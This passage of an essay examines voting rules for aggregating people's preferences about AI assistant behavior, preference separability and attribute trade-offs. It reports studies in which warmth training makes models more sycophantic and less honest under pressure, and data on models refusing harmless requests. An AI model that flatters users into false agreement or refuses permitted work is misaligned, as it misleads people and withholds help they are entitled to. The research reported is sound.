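In practice, the algorithm must estimate the weights, so it is only approximately strategyproof. Suppose the possible medians for caution run from −0.2 to 0.5. Raising caution above 0 is harmful if the true median is negative, and lowering it below 0 is harmful if the true median is positive, so the pessimistic choice is 0. A labeler who wants more caution may be able to push the whole range above 0 by exaggerating, which would make the pessimistic choice positive.

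Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any lie is at most a constant times

*κ* · √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler and *δ* is the allowed probability of failure. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The factor *κ* measures how badly the comparisons cover the policies that the algorithm might choose. It has to take account of every policy, not just the best one, because a lie could lead almost anywhere. Labelers cannot influence *κ*, which depends on the answers they see and not on the ones they pick.

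According to the paper, the remaining exaggeration is harmless. A labeler has no reason to reverse the sign of a weight, and overstating a weight that has the right sign only makes that sign easier for the algorithm to detect.

The paper also proves a bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward. One part of the bound grows in proportion to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so if the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The other part shrinks like √(*d*/*k*). The paper therefore concludes that the algorithm approaches the best policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase.

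That conclusion relies on the median of many people's weights approaching their mean, which doesn't happen when opinion is skewed. In the table with Chloe's weight of 4, the median for caution is −0.5 but the mean is 0.83, so the algorithm minimizes caution when the best average reward requires maximizing it. In a large population with equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chloe, both figures would stay the same however many labelers took part. The convergence result is therefore believable when opinion on a feature is spread fairly evenly around the average, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

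### Voting on answers instead of attributes

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the same linear rewards but don't need a box. They model deployment as a stream of queries, each with a prompt and two candidate answers, and let people vote on each query.

They summarize a model by its impact vector,

*ψ* = the average over queries of (*p* − ½) · *α*,

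where *α* is the difference between the features of the two answers and *p* is the probability that the model chooses the first. The impact vector records how much of each feature the model delivers compared with tossing a coin. In the example with three questions, (2,0) and (0,2) are impact vectors. A person's welfare is the weighted sum of its entries, using that person's weights, so two models with the same impact vector are equally good for everybody.

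The possible impacts of each query form a line segment, which runs from always choosing one answer to always choosing the other. The sum of these segments is a shape called a zonotope. For the three queries, it is a hexagon with corners at (2,0), (0,2), (−2,2), (−2,0), (0,−2) and (2,−2). The zonotope would be a box only if the two answers to each query differed in just one feature.

The group then settles each query by a vote. The voting rule may be a majority, a quota or a weighted lottery, and it may differ between queries. A vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof and unanimous. A person's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and in each term that person controls only their own vote. Voting honestly for the answer they prefer on each query makes every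 term, and therefore the whole sum, as large as possible, whatever the others do.

In the example, everyone votes for A on the first two questions. On question 3, A is worth two points more than B to Ana and four points more to Chloe, while B is worth eight points more to Ben. A wins by two votes to one, and the impact is (2,0). Ana gets this result without having to exaggerate. But the total reward is 20, compared with 22 at (0,2), because the votes don't reflect how strongly Ben prefers B.

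The method doesn't need the box because the group chooses answers to queries rather than combinations of features, and the answer to one query doesn't limit the answer to the next. The outcomes still form a product space, but its dimensions are now queries with two possible answers each. The rules are closely related to generalized median voter schemes, with queries in place of attributes.

Voting on answers can also handle some interactions between preferences that make voting on attributes fail. If Ana wants a warm answer to be less cautious than a cold one, she can vote for the answer with the mix she prefers. To model this, the developer adds the product of caution and warmth as another feature. Adding it only changes the shape of the zonotope, whereas a box would no longer be possible because the product depends on the other two features.

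### What the method still assumes

The method assumes that each person's welfare is linear in the features, so the features have to capture everything people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the guarantees apply only to an approximation if the features leave something out or if training also changes the model's internal representation of answers.

To turn the votes into one trained model, the developer also has to know which queries the assistant will receive. The incentives don't depend on this knowledge, because voting honestly on each query is best for any mix of queries. Training one model from the votes is possible because, as the paper shows, a linear model can achieve any impact inside the zonotope, and a sequence of such models can come as close as desired to any impact on the edge. The model may answer particular queries differently from the votes, but everyone's average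 welfare is the same.

The limit of two answers per query also matters, because a real assistant can respond to a prompt in many ways. With three or more candidate answers, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem may apply to a single query unless the features restrict how people can rank the answers.

Because the paper defines welfare as a sum over queries, it also assumes that nobody cares whether the answers are consistent with one another. It does not list this assumption among its limitations. Suppose the weights for caution and warmth are (1,2) for Ana, (−2,−1) for Ben and (1,−1) for Chloe, and they vote on the same questions as before.

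| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | B |
| Ben | B | B | B |
| Chloe | A | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | B |

The majority wants more caution on question 1 and less warmth on question 2, but on question 3 it gives up caution for warmth. No single set of weights would produce these three answers. The impacts cancel out to (0,0), which is the impact of a model that tosses a coin on every query, and no other linear model has this impact. By the formula, the elected assistant and the coin-tossing one are equally good for all three people, but a person who wants the assistant to behave predictably would surely see a difference.

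Political neutrality raises the same issue. Someone may want an assistant to criticize a left-wing politician only if it is equally willing to criticize a right-wing one, so their best answer to the first query depends on the answer to the second. This dependence can give them a reason to misreport their preferences. Voting on answers therefore replaces the assumption that preferences are separable across attributes with the assumption that they are separable across queries.

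### Whether ordinary training is already strategyproof

In ordinary training, the developer usually pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the resulting model has the same impact as a lottery that answers each query by drawing one labeler at random and following that labeler's choice. The result requires labelers to compare the same mix of queries that the assistant will face.

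If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, the lottery is one of the per-query voting rules, and pooled training is strategyproof. If each labeler also has the same chance of being drawn for every query, the rule is a random dictatorship, which has the same average effect as picking one labeler at random and giving them their ideal assistant.

This is compatible with the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the two results differ in what a labeler can exaggerate. Suppose Ana values one answer to a query one point more than the other. Under the noisy model of choice, an honest Ana picks it 73 percent of the time. If she always picks it, and each of the three labelers is equally likely to be drawn, the lottery selects that answer about 9 percentage points more often. If she valued it five points more, she would honestly pick it more than 99 percent of the time,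 and always picking it would add only about 0.2 percentage points. In the limiting case, her honest choices are certain, so she cannot exaggerate them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is not strategyproof outside this limit, because a person always gains by multiplying all their weights by a number above 1. However, Ana does best by choosing her preferred answer every time. She has no reason to choose an answer she dislikes, so she manipulates only by hiding her doubts. The model's impact then moves closer to that of the random dictatorship, which is strategyproof.

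The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize estimate each labeler's weights and then maximize either the average reward or the reward of the worst-off labeler. In these methods, the strength of a preference counts even when labelers choose with perfect consistency, so the lie about length still works. Pooled training in the limiting case, by contrast, counts only which answer each person chose.

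The proof that pooled training is strategyproof also depends on how the developer uses the fitted model. It applies only if the assistant chooses answers with the probabilities the model predicts, and many developers instead train the assistant to produce the answers the model scores highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) recounts research showing that common training objectives amount to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Under that rule, a labeler who fears that answer B will beat answer A can lower B's score by ranking a poor third answer above it. Developers should therefore not assume that pooled training is strategyproof outside quite narrow conditions.

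### What the lottery costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people want something badly and most others are mildly opposed. They also estimated how much welfare it loses in practice by fitting linear preferences to people's choices in four datasets. In the Community Alignment dataset, people compared answers from language models. The study kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, and described each answer by 15 features derived from its text. The other three datasets concern kidney allocation, a food charity called 412 Food Rescue, and the Moral Machine, a large online survey of trolley problems.

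| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery loses less welfare when more people agree, since it follows the minority less often. For language model answers, people split about 80 to 20 on the average query, and the lottery loses about a quarter of the achievable welfare. A majority vote on each query would also be strategyproof and would probably lose less, unless minorities tend to feel much more strongly. The paper's comparison doesn't include majority voting.

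When choices are nearly deterministic, the lottery spreads welfare more evenly than either pooled training or maximizing total welfare, but all three leave some Community Alignment annotators worse off than they would be with a model that answers at random. The paper also computes policies that maximize total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. These protect the worst-off people but reduce average welfare, and the paper does not claim that they are strategyproof.

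These figures measure how much is lost when people vote honestly under a strategyproof rule. They do not show how often people lie, because the study computed the outcomes from fitted preferences and gave nobody a chance to manipulate them.

The study tested how well linear rewards describe people's choices by comparing them with a model that adds the square of each feature, so that it can represent a preference for a middle level. For kidney allocation, the richer model predicted 89.1 percent of held-out choices correctly, compared with 87.8 percent for the linear model. It did worse on the food charity and Moral Machine data, probably because there were too few comparisons per person. On Community Alignment, it raised accuracy from 74.5 to 77.3 percent, but its predicted probabilities were less reliable. If the richer model were right, a developer who relied on linear rewards for Community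 Alignment would lose about 4 percent of the achievable welfare.

Squared terms cannot show whether one feature changes how much of another people want. The study tested for such interactions only on the Moral Machine data, where a model with products of features also predicted choices worse than the linear model. That test had about 69 comparisons per person for 190 possible pairs of features, so it could easily have missed real interactions.

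## Whether people's preferences about AI behavior are separable

To know whether Ana might gain by misreporting under the coordinate-wise median, we need to know how much her preferred level of caution changes with the assistant's warmth, if at all. If it changes in the same way for everyone, the group may be able to vote on other attributes instead, such as the sum and the difference of caution and warmth.

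We know of no study that asks people this about AI behavior, though one may exist. Political scientists have run the same test on public policy, and it would be easy to adapt.

### Asking for the ideal level more than once

Organizers could fix warmth at 2, then 5, then 8, and each time ask people what level of caution they want. Suppose Ana wants half a level less caution for each extra level of warmth, Chloe wants half a level more, and Ben's preferences are separable. With their usual ideal points, they would answer as follows.

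| Warmth fixed at | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.67 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 4.67 |

Two of the three people have preferences that violate the theory's condition, but the average doesn't change. The organizers therefore have to look at each person's answers separately.

They should also ask the reverse question, about ideal warmth at fixed levels of caution. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, give the formula for a person with quadratic loss. If the first attribute is at *p*₁, the best level of the second is

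*v*₂ − (*a*₁₂/*a*₂₂)(*p*₁ − *v*₁),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the person's ideal levels, *a*₂₂ is the weight on the second attribute and *a*₁₂ measures the interaction. The reverse question gives a second slope, with *a*₁₁ in place of *a*₂₂. Multiplying the two slopes gives the largest share of a person's loss that a lie about one attribute can save under the medians. Both of Ana's slopes are −0.5, so the product is the 25 percent found earlier.

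To make people's answers more reliable, the organizers should show them sample AI answers at each level, since "warmth 8" means little by itself. They should also ask people to assume that the developer can set both attributes exactly. Otherwise, people may report a belief about training instead of a preference. Some questions should be repeated, because a person who says 5 once and 6 the next time may just be inconsistent. In the kidney allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, 23 percent of the comparisons repeated one that the person had already seen, and people changed their choice on 6.9 percent of the repeats.

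The order of the questions also affects people's answers. Someone who has just been thinking about a very warm assistant may answer the question about caution with that assistant in mind. In two survey experiments, Lacy (2001, *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses*) found that nonseparable preferences explained why answers changed with question order, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. Randomizing the question order in an ordinary survey on caution and warmth would therefore give organizers an easy first indication of whether the two interact.

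A conjoint experiment is a less direct way to run the test. People choose between assistants whose attributes the researcher varies at random, and the researcher uses their choices to infer what they want. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents an open-source platform for such experiments and mentions an earlier experiment on user interfaces for generative AI. To detect interactions, the researcher must include a product term for each pair of attributes. Fitting a quadratic loss then requires estimating 9 numbers per person for three attributes and 65 for ten, so each person would have to make many choices.

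Researchers often pool people's answers so that they need less data from each person. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) uses a neural network to predict each person's preferences from traits such as age, education and party. In one candidate-choice experiment, the average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero, although the method estimated that 83 percent of respondents preferred female candidates. But the method estimates the average preference of people who share the same observed traits, so if Ana and Chloe were alike in age, education and party, their opposite interactions would cancel out. It also assumes there are no interactions unless the researcher adds them.

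Conjoint choices and direct questions may give different results, so it would be worth using both. In a tax experiment that Acharya and colleagues reanalyzed, 401 respondents had also stated their ideal rates for the lowest and highest incomes. The gap between those two rates correlated at 0.43 with the gap inferred from their choices.

### How common nonseparable preferences are in politics

*Nonseparable Preferences and Issue Packaging in Elections* (Lacy and Niou, 2013) reports a 2004 survey that asked Americans conditional questions. For example, respondents said what should happen to taxes if the government cut education spending by 25 percent, and again if it raised education spending by 25 percent. Anyone whose two answers differed counted as having nonseparable preferences on taxes. The table shows six of the twelve issues, with about 620 respondents for each except the last, which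 had 451.

| Issue | Condition that varied | Share with nonseparable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Education spending | 53.9% |
| Medicare spending | Defense spending | 36.1% |
| Immigration | National health care | 24.8% |
| Free trade | Privatizing Social Security | 23.5% |
| Same-sex marriage | Same-sex adoption | 4.6% |
| Background checks for gun owners | Assault weapons ban | 3.2% |

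The figure for taxes probably overstates how many people have a true preference interaction. Most of these respondents wanted taxes to rise and fall with education spending, but many may have been expressing a belief about how the government could pay for it rather than a preference. The figure for Medicare is also doubtful, because about as many people wanted Medicare spending to move with defense spending (18.5 percent) as wanted it to move the other way (17.6 percent). This could be real disagreement, but careless answers would produce the same pattern.

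Same-sex marriage and adoption are closely related issues, and people who favored one presumably tended to favor the other, but hardly anyone's view on marriage depended on what happened with adoption. People's preferences about an AI's caution and warmth could likewise be correlated without their preference on one depending on the outcome for the other.

On most of the issues, self-described moderates were more likely than others to have nonseparable preferences. On taxes, 59.5 percent of moderates had them, compared with 48.5 percent of others. If the same were true of AI behavior, it would be a problem for using medians, because the reports of people near the middle are the most likely to change the result.

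When two attributes can each only be on or off, organizers can ask people to rank all four combinations. Lacy, Niou and colleagues discuss this method for party control of the presidency and Congress in *Measuring Preferences for Divided Government* (2017). As with jokes and swearing, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are separable. In another 8, the preference about one branch depends on which party controls the other, but not the reverse.

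They also show why asking about the interaction directly is risky. A standard American survey asks whether it is better for one party to control both branches or for the parties to split control. In 2004, when Republicans held Congress, supporters of the Democratic candidate John Kerry overwhelmingly favored split control. Many may have wanted Democrats in charge of both branches, but the question didn't offer that answer. Similarly, a person who is asked "Should caution depend on warmth?" might say yes just because they want a more cautious assistant.

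Other researchers infer interactions from how people vote. Stoetzer and Zittlau did this for elections in the Netherlands, the United States and Germany, using voters' and parties' positions on an economic and a social dimension. Their measure of interaction runs from −1 to 1 and corresponds to *e* in the loss function *a*² + 2*eab* + *b*², so its square is the share of the loss that a voter could avoid by lying.

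| Election | Voters | Estimated interaction | 95% interval | Its square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 1979 | 529 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1 | 100% |
| United States 2008 | 1,133 | 0.67 | 0.19 to 1 | 45% |
| Germany 2009 | 619 | 0.49 | 0.06 to 0.85 | 24% |

In all three countries, voters who found a party too far to the right on economic issues minded less if it was more liberal than they were on social issues. *Vote Choice and the Nonseparability of Economic and Social Issues* reports the same pattern for US presidential elections from 1996 to 2016. The Dutch estimate means that voters there behaved as if they had combined the two dimensions into one.

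These interactions are far too large to ignore if they describe individuals. But Stoetzer and Zittlau assume that all voters in an election share the same interaction, so their estimates don't show how many people have one. The conditional questions are better evidence of that, and they suggest that the share depends heavily on the pair of issues. We therefore can't assume that a percentage found for tax policy also holds for an assistant's caution and warmth.

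### What ratings of AI answers can tell us

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Their statistical model describes each answer by its accuracy and thirteen style features, including length, emoji, positive or negative tone, and tentative wording. It allows people to differ in how much they care about each feature. But it adds up the features' effects, so for a given prompt, someone's taste for tentative wording cannot depend on the answer's length. The model assumes that preferences are separable between features, so its results are not evidence that they are.

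*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants also judged seven attributes, such as factuality, safety and creativity, but only for the answer they liked best in each conversation. We therefore can't tell how they perceived the answers they rejected, or whether they would have accepted less creativity in a safer answer.

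PRISM also has too little data on each person. Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights on single features only poorly from a median of six conversations per participant. Information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. Interactions are harder to estimate than single weights, so estimating them would take far more than six conversations per person.

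The same study gives a reason to show people sample answers when asking for ideal levels. Participants who said an attribute was important to them did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text-based measure of it. Concrete requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' interaction test on the Moral Machine data comes closest to what the theory requires, because they fitted the product terms separately for each person in a random sample of 200. Adding the product terms lowered the share of correct predictions from 60.1 to 58.1 percent. Adding only squared terms lowered it by about as much, which suggests that both models had too many parameters for the data.

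The kidney allocation data would have allowed a stronger test, since each person made about 480 comparisons and five features form only ten pairs. The data on language model answers has too few comparisons for such a test, about 57 per person for 105 possible pairs.

### Patterns that look like interactions

Ratings of different attributes often rise and fall together. Warm answers might get high accuracy ratings because the models that write warmly also happen to be accurate. There may also be a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of an answer influences how they judge its specific qualities. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment with chatbots that gave feedback in different styles, some participants who thought a chatbot's tone was wrong also doubted its competence. A halo effect changes how accurate an answer seems, but it doesn't show whether the person's ideal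 level of caution would change with warmth.

Even a real statistical interaction in one person's ratings may be harmless. Suppose Ben gives these ratings out of 10:

| | No emoji | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| No jokes | 4 | 8 |
| Jokes | 7 | 9 |

Jokes add three points to Ben's rating without emoji but only one point with them, perhaps because there is little room left at the top of the scale. An analyst would find an interaction of −2. But Ben's preferences are still separable, because he prefers jokes with or without emoji and emoji with or without jokes, so he has no reason to lie in a vote on the two features. For scales such as caution, a study that compares only "high" and "low" levels can make the opposite mistake and miss that a person's ideal level shifts with another feature.

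Averaging interactions across people also makes opposite ones cancel, as Ana's and Chloe's did. Even a nonzero average is ambiguous. If people's ideal caution falls by an average of 0.1 levels for each extra level of warmth, everyone may have a weak interaction that is hardly worth exploiting, or one person in five may have an interaction as strong as Ana's while the others have none.

### Medical questions and fiction

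Someone may want more caution on medical questions than in fiction. This is a dependence on context, and it does not by itself make preferences nonseparable. Suppose half of all questions are medical and half concern fiction, and Ana wants caution 8 for the first kind and 2 for the second. If the assistant must have a single level *c*, her average loss from caution is

½(*c* − 8)² + ½(*c* − 2)² = (*c* − 5)² + 9.

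Her best single level of caution is 5 at any level of warmth, and her preferences are still single-peaked, so she can vote honestly. But if she gets 5, she still loses 9 points because the assistant is not cautious enough about medicine and too cautious in fiction. Voting on caution separately for each context could remove that loss.

Splitting attributes by context can also restore separability if people were inferring the context from one of the attributes. Someone asked how cautious a warm assistant should be may imagine a user seeking comfort about an illness, but imagine a programmer when asked about a cool assistant. Their preferred level of caution then seems to depend on warmth when it actually depends on the topic. If the organizers ask only about medical questions, that person may prefer the same level of caution regardless of warmth. The test should therefore always specify a context.

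If the interaction is real, splitting the vote by context only confines it to the contexts where it occurs, and makes it stronger there. Suppose the father who wants more caution in a warm assistant, because his son might confide in it, has this concern only in personal conversations. Suppose also that these make up a quarter of all conversations, and that *e* is −0.5 in them and 0 elsewhere. In a single vote for all contexts, his average *e* is −0.125, so lying can reduce his loss by at most 1.6 percent. In a separate vote on personal conversations, lying can reduce his loss in those conversations by up to 25 percent.

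Splitting an attribute can also create new interactions. If the assistant is incautious in fiction, people can get dangerous medical information by asking for a story about a doctor. Ben might then see little point in strict caution on medical questions, so his best level for medicine would depend on the level for fiction. Before the split, a single attribute covered both medicine and fiction, so this interaction could not arise.

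Existing data do not make clear how much context changes what individuals want. Fradkin and colleagues found that the average weights on style and accuracy vary with the prompt. In their simulations, a system that chose among ten models' answers according to the prompt beat the best single model 54 percent of the time, and one that also knew the user's tastes did so 65 percent of the time. But they assume that a person's taste in style, such as a liking for longer answers, differs from the average by the same amount on every prompt. Their model therefore cannot show whether one person wants much more caution on medical questions while another wants only a little more.

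Splitting has other drawbacks. With ten contexts, caution and warmth become twenty attributes, and each person has to report twenty levels instead of two. With more than two attributes, the medians are also no longer guaranteed to be efficient. Somebody has to decide where one context ends and another begins, and the assistant has to recognize which one it is in. A novelist's question about poisons could count as medicine or as fiction, and the group might have voted for opposite answers in those two contexts.

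## Whether AI attributes can be set independently

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all have separable preferences, they can rely on the coordinate-wise median only if the developer can build every combination on the ballot. Changing one attribute of a model often changes another. For example, models trained to sound warm make more factual errors, and models pushed to refuse harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

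A link between two attributes may be a hard limit, where no method could produce a certain combination of them. It may instead be a side effect of the developer's method, which a better method would avoid. Or the two attributes may overlap in how people define or measure them. For example, if a neutrality score counts refusals as bias, an assistant that declines every political question can't get a perfect score, but the group can fix this by not counting refusals as bias. Only a hard limit makes the feasible set permanently smaller than a product space, though a side effect can still restrict what a developer can offer today.

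One model with a given combination of attributes is enough to show that the combination is possible. Proving that a combination is impossible is harder, because a failed attempt to produce it shows only that one method didn't work.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer tone without changing their content, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each model with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

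| Subject of the questions | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Error rates, originally 4 to 35 percent, rose by 7.4 percentage points overall. The rise was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when they stated a wrong belief along with the question. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the overall rise only to 7.0 points.

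The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost some general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, which suggests that a developer can make a model warmer without making it less likely to refuse such requests.

To check that warmth caused the errors, rather than the extra training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, and the cold models always made fewer errors than the warm ones.

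Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison lacked a model trained with no change of tone. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm ones. Training on the original answers hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. On a test of common falsehoods, Llama's score fell by 9 points in both cases. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests.

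Both results could be right, even though the two controls seem to contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and about ten times as many conversations as the other study. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any training of this kind, and larger ones mainly from the warm version. Rewriting an answer may also change more than its tone, so neither control isolates warmth perfectly.

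In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set whose questions resembled the tests. One version had warm answers throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the topic: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores out of 100 for trivia and for honesty. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise.

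| Model | Trivia: original | Trivia: always warm | Trivia: tone by topic | Honesty: original | Honesty: always warm | Honesty: tone by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 66 | 67 | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 51 | 57 | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 49 | 45 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Constant warmth hardly affected trivia scores, and automatic ratings of empathy were nearly always higher for the warm version than for the other two. A model can therefore become warmer and keep its factual recall. But honesty fell in all three models. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's 9-point drop could be due to chance, but Llama's 23-point drop almost certainly isn't.

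Varying the tone by topic did better on honesty, but it doesn't give a group that votes for a warmth of 9 what it asked for, because it splits warmth into separate settings for different contexts.

The effect of warmth also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports tests of 13 open-weight models playing characters that varied in agreeableness. More agreeable characters made some models more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user who is wrong, while other models showed no link or the reverse. Shi and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they instructed models to be warm. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 and raised Llama's mathematics score from 39 to 65.

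The loss of factual accuracy seems to be a side effect of particular training methods, because a hard limit would not appear in some cases and disappear in others. The loss of honesty may partly come from how warmth is defined, since Ibrahim and colleagues count validating language as a sign of warmth. If a warmth score of 10 means agreeing with whatever the user believes, no assistant can also score 10 on accuracy, because users are sometimes wrong. But an assistant can correct people kindly, if warmth means kindness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the answers of skilled therapists, though they do not say whether this would preserve both attributes. Under either definition, the conflict involves only two attributes.

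### Caution and helpfulness

An assistant can be too cautious and refuse harmless requests, or not cautious enough and comply with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models. These are some of their results on one set of prompts.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
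| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Llama and DeepSeek look like two ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both and Airavata does badly on both.

A developer may be unable to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests without also making it answer more harmful ones. Comparing models can hide this trade-off, because some are better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. Researchers can test for it within a single model by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) that goes with some behavior, and pushing the activations along it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that pushing toward refusal makes a model refuse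 more requests of both kinds. The model discriminates best at intermediate strengths, and with a strong enough push it refuses harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate.

*OPIUM* (2026) describes a form of steering that pursues safety and helpfulness together and can improve on this. Its figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless requests fully answered |
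|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Plain steering toward refusal | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| Steering with both aims | 27.5% | 61.3% |

The last version does better than the original on both measures, so it was possible to improve both at once. But plain steering still prevents far more harm, and on Llama-3.1-8B the second method recovered only about 2 points of the lost helpfulness.

Newer commercial models have greatly eased the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless ones, at least on routine tests by their developers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model handled single harmful requests safely at a high rate while wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones than almost any other recent model. *Section 8*, an online digest of an earlier Anthropic report, gives figures for two older models. Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06 percent of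 harmless requests, compared with 0.71 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but handled only 97.8 percent of harmful ones safely, compared with 99.3 percent. Almost the whole difference on harmful requests came from a single topic, illegal and controlled substances, so these figures may not reflect a general trade-off.

The trade-off remains on harder material. Anthropic found that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, the company deliberately chose filters that block some harmless uses because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that an older model's few wrongful refusals mostly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test on national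 security and public safety, no model kept both harmful compliance below 15 percent and wrongful refusals below 2 percent.

On these topics, people with different purposes can use the same words. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get past a certain kind of lock, and ten of them are burglars. If they all type the same sentence and the assistant knows nothing else about them, it can help everyone, help no one, or choose at random whom to help. Helping a random half would help about 495 honest people and five burglars. No training method can make it help the 990 and refuse the ten. The developer can loosen this limit by giving the assistant more information, for instance by verifying that someone is a locksmith.

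For most requests, then, the trade-off between caution and helpfulness is a side effect that developers have largely removed, but for ambiguous requests it is a hard limit on how cautious and helpful a model can be at once. If people vote on only these two attributes, the pair of medians is feasible as long as every voter's ideal point is, because a model can achieve any mixture of two policies by choosing between them at random.

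The group also has to define caution. If caution is the share of doubtful requests that the assistant declines, and helpfulness is the share that it answers, the two always add up to 100 percent. Setting one then determines the other, so the group should hold a single vote for both.

### Political neutrality, accuracy and directness

An older result suggested that truthfulness and neutrality might conflict. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, on several datasets of true and false statements. The reward models tended to prefer left-leaning statements. This preference could come from the datasets' choice and wording of statements, so it doesn't show that accuracy requires a political lean.

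Later evidence makes a fixed link between truthfulness and political views less likely. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) steered three models to reduce hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims. The models' political views also shifted, by amounts ranging from 25 percent to the right to 28 percent to the left. If truthfulness moved models toward one side, the shifts should have gone in the same direction. However, reducing hallucination differs from training on true statements, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing.

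The companies' own evaluations provide more evidence about directness. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. An AI grader judged whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether its answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
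|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok 4 was even-handed and refused almost nothing, so a model doesn't have to avoid politics to be neutral. It doesn't have to hedge constantly either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned opposing views only slightly more often than Llama 4 but was far more even-handed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, though GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched its judgments 92 percent of the time.

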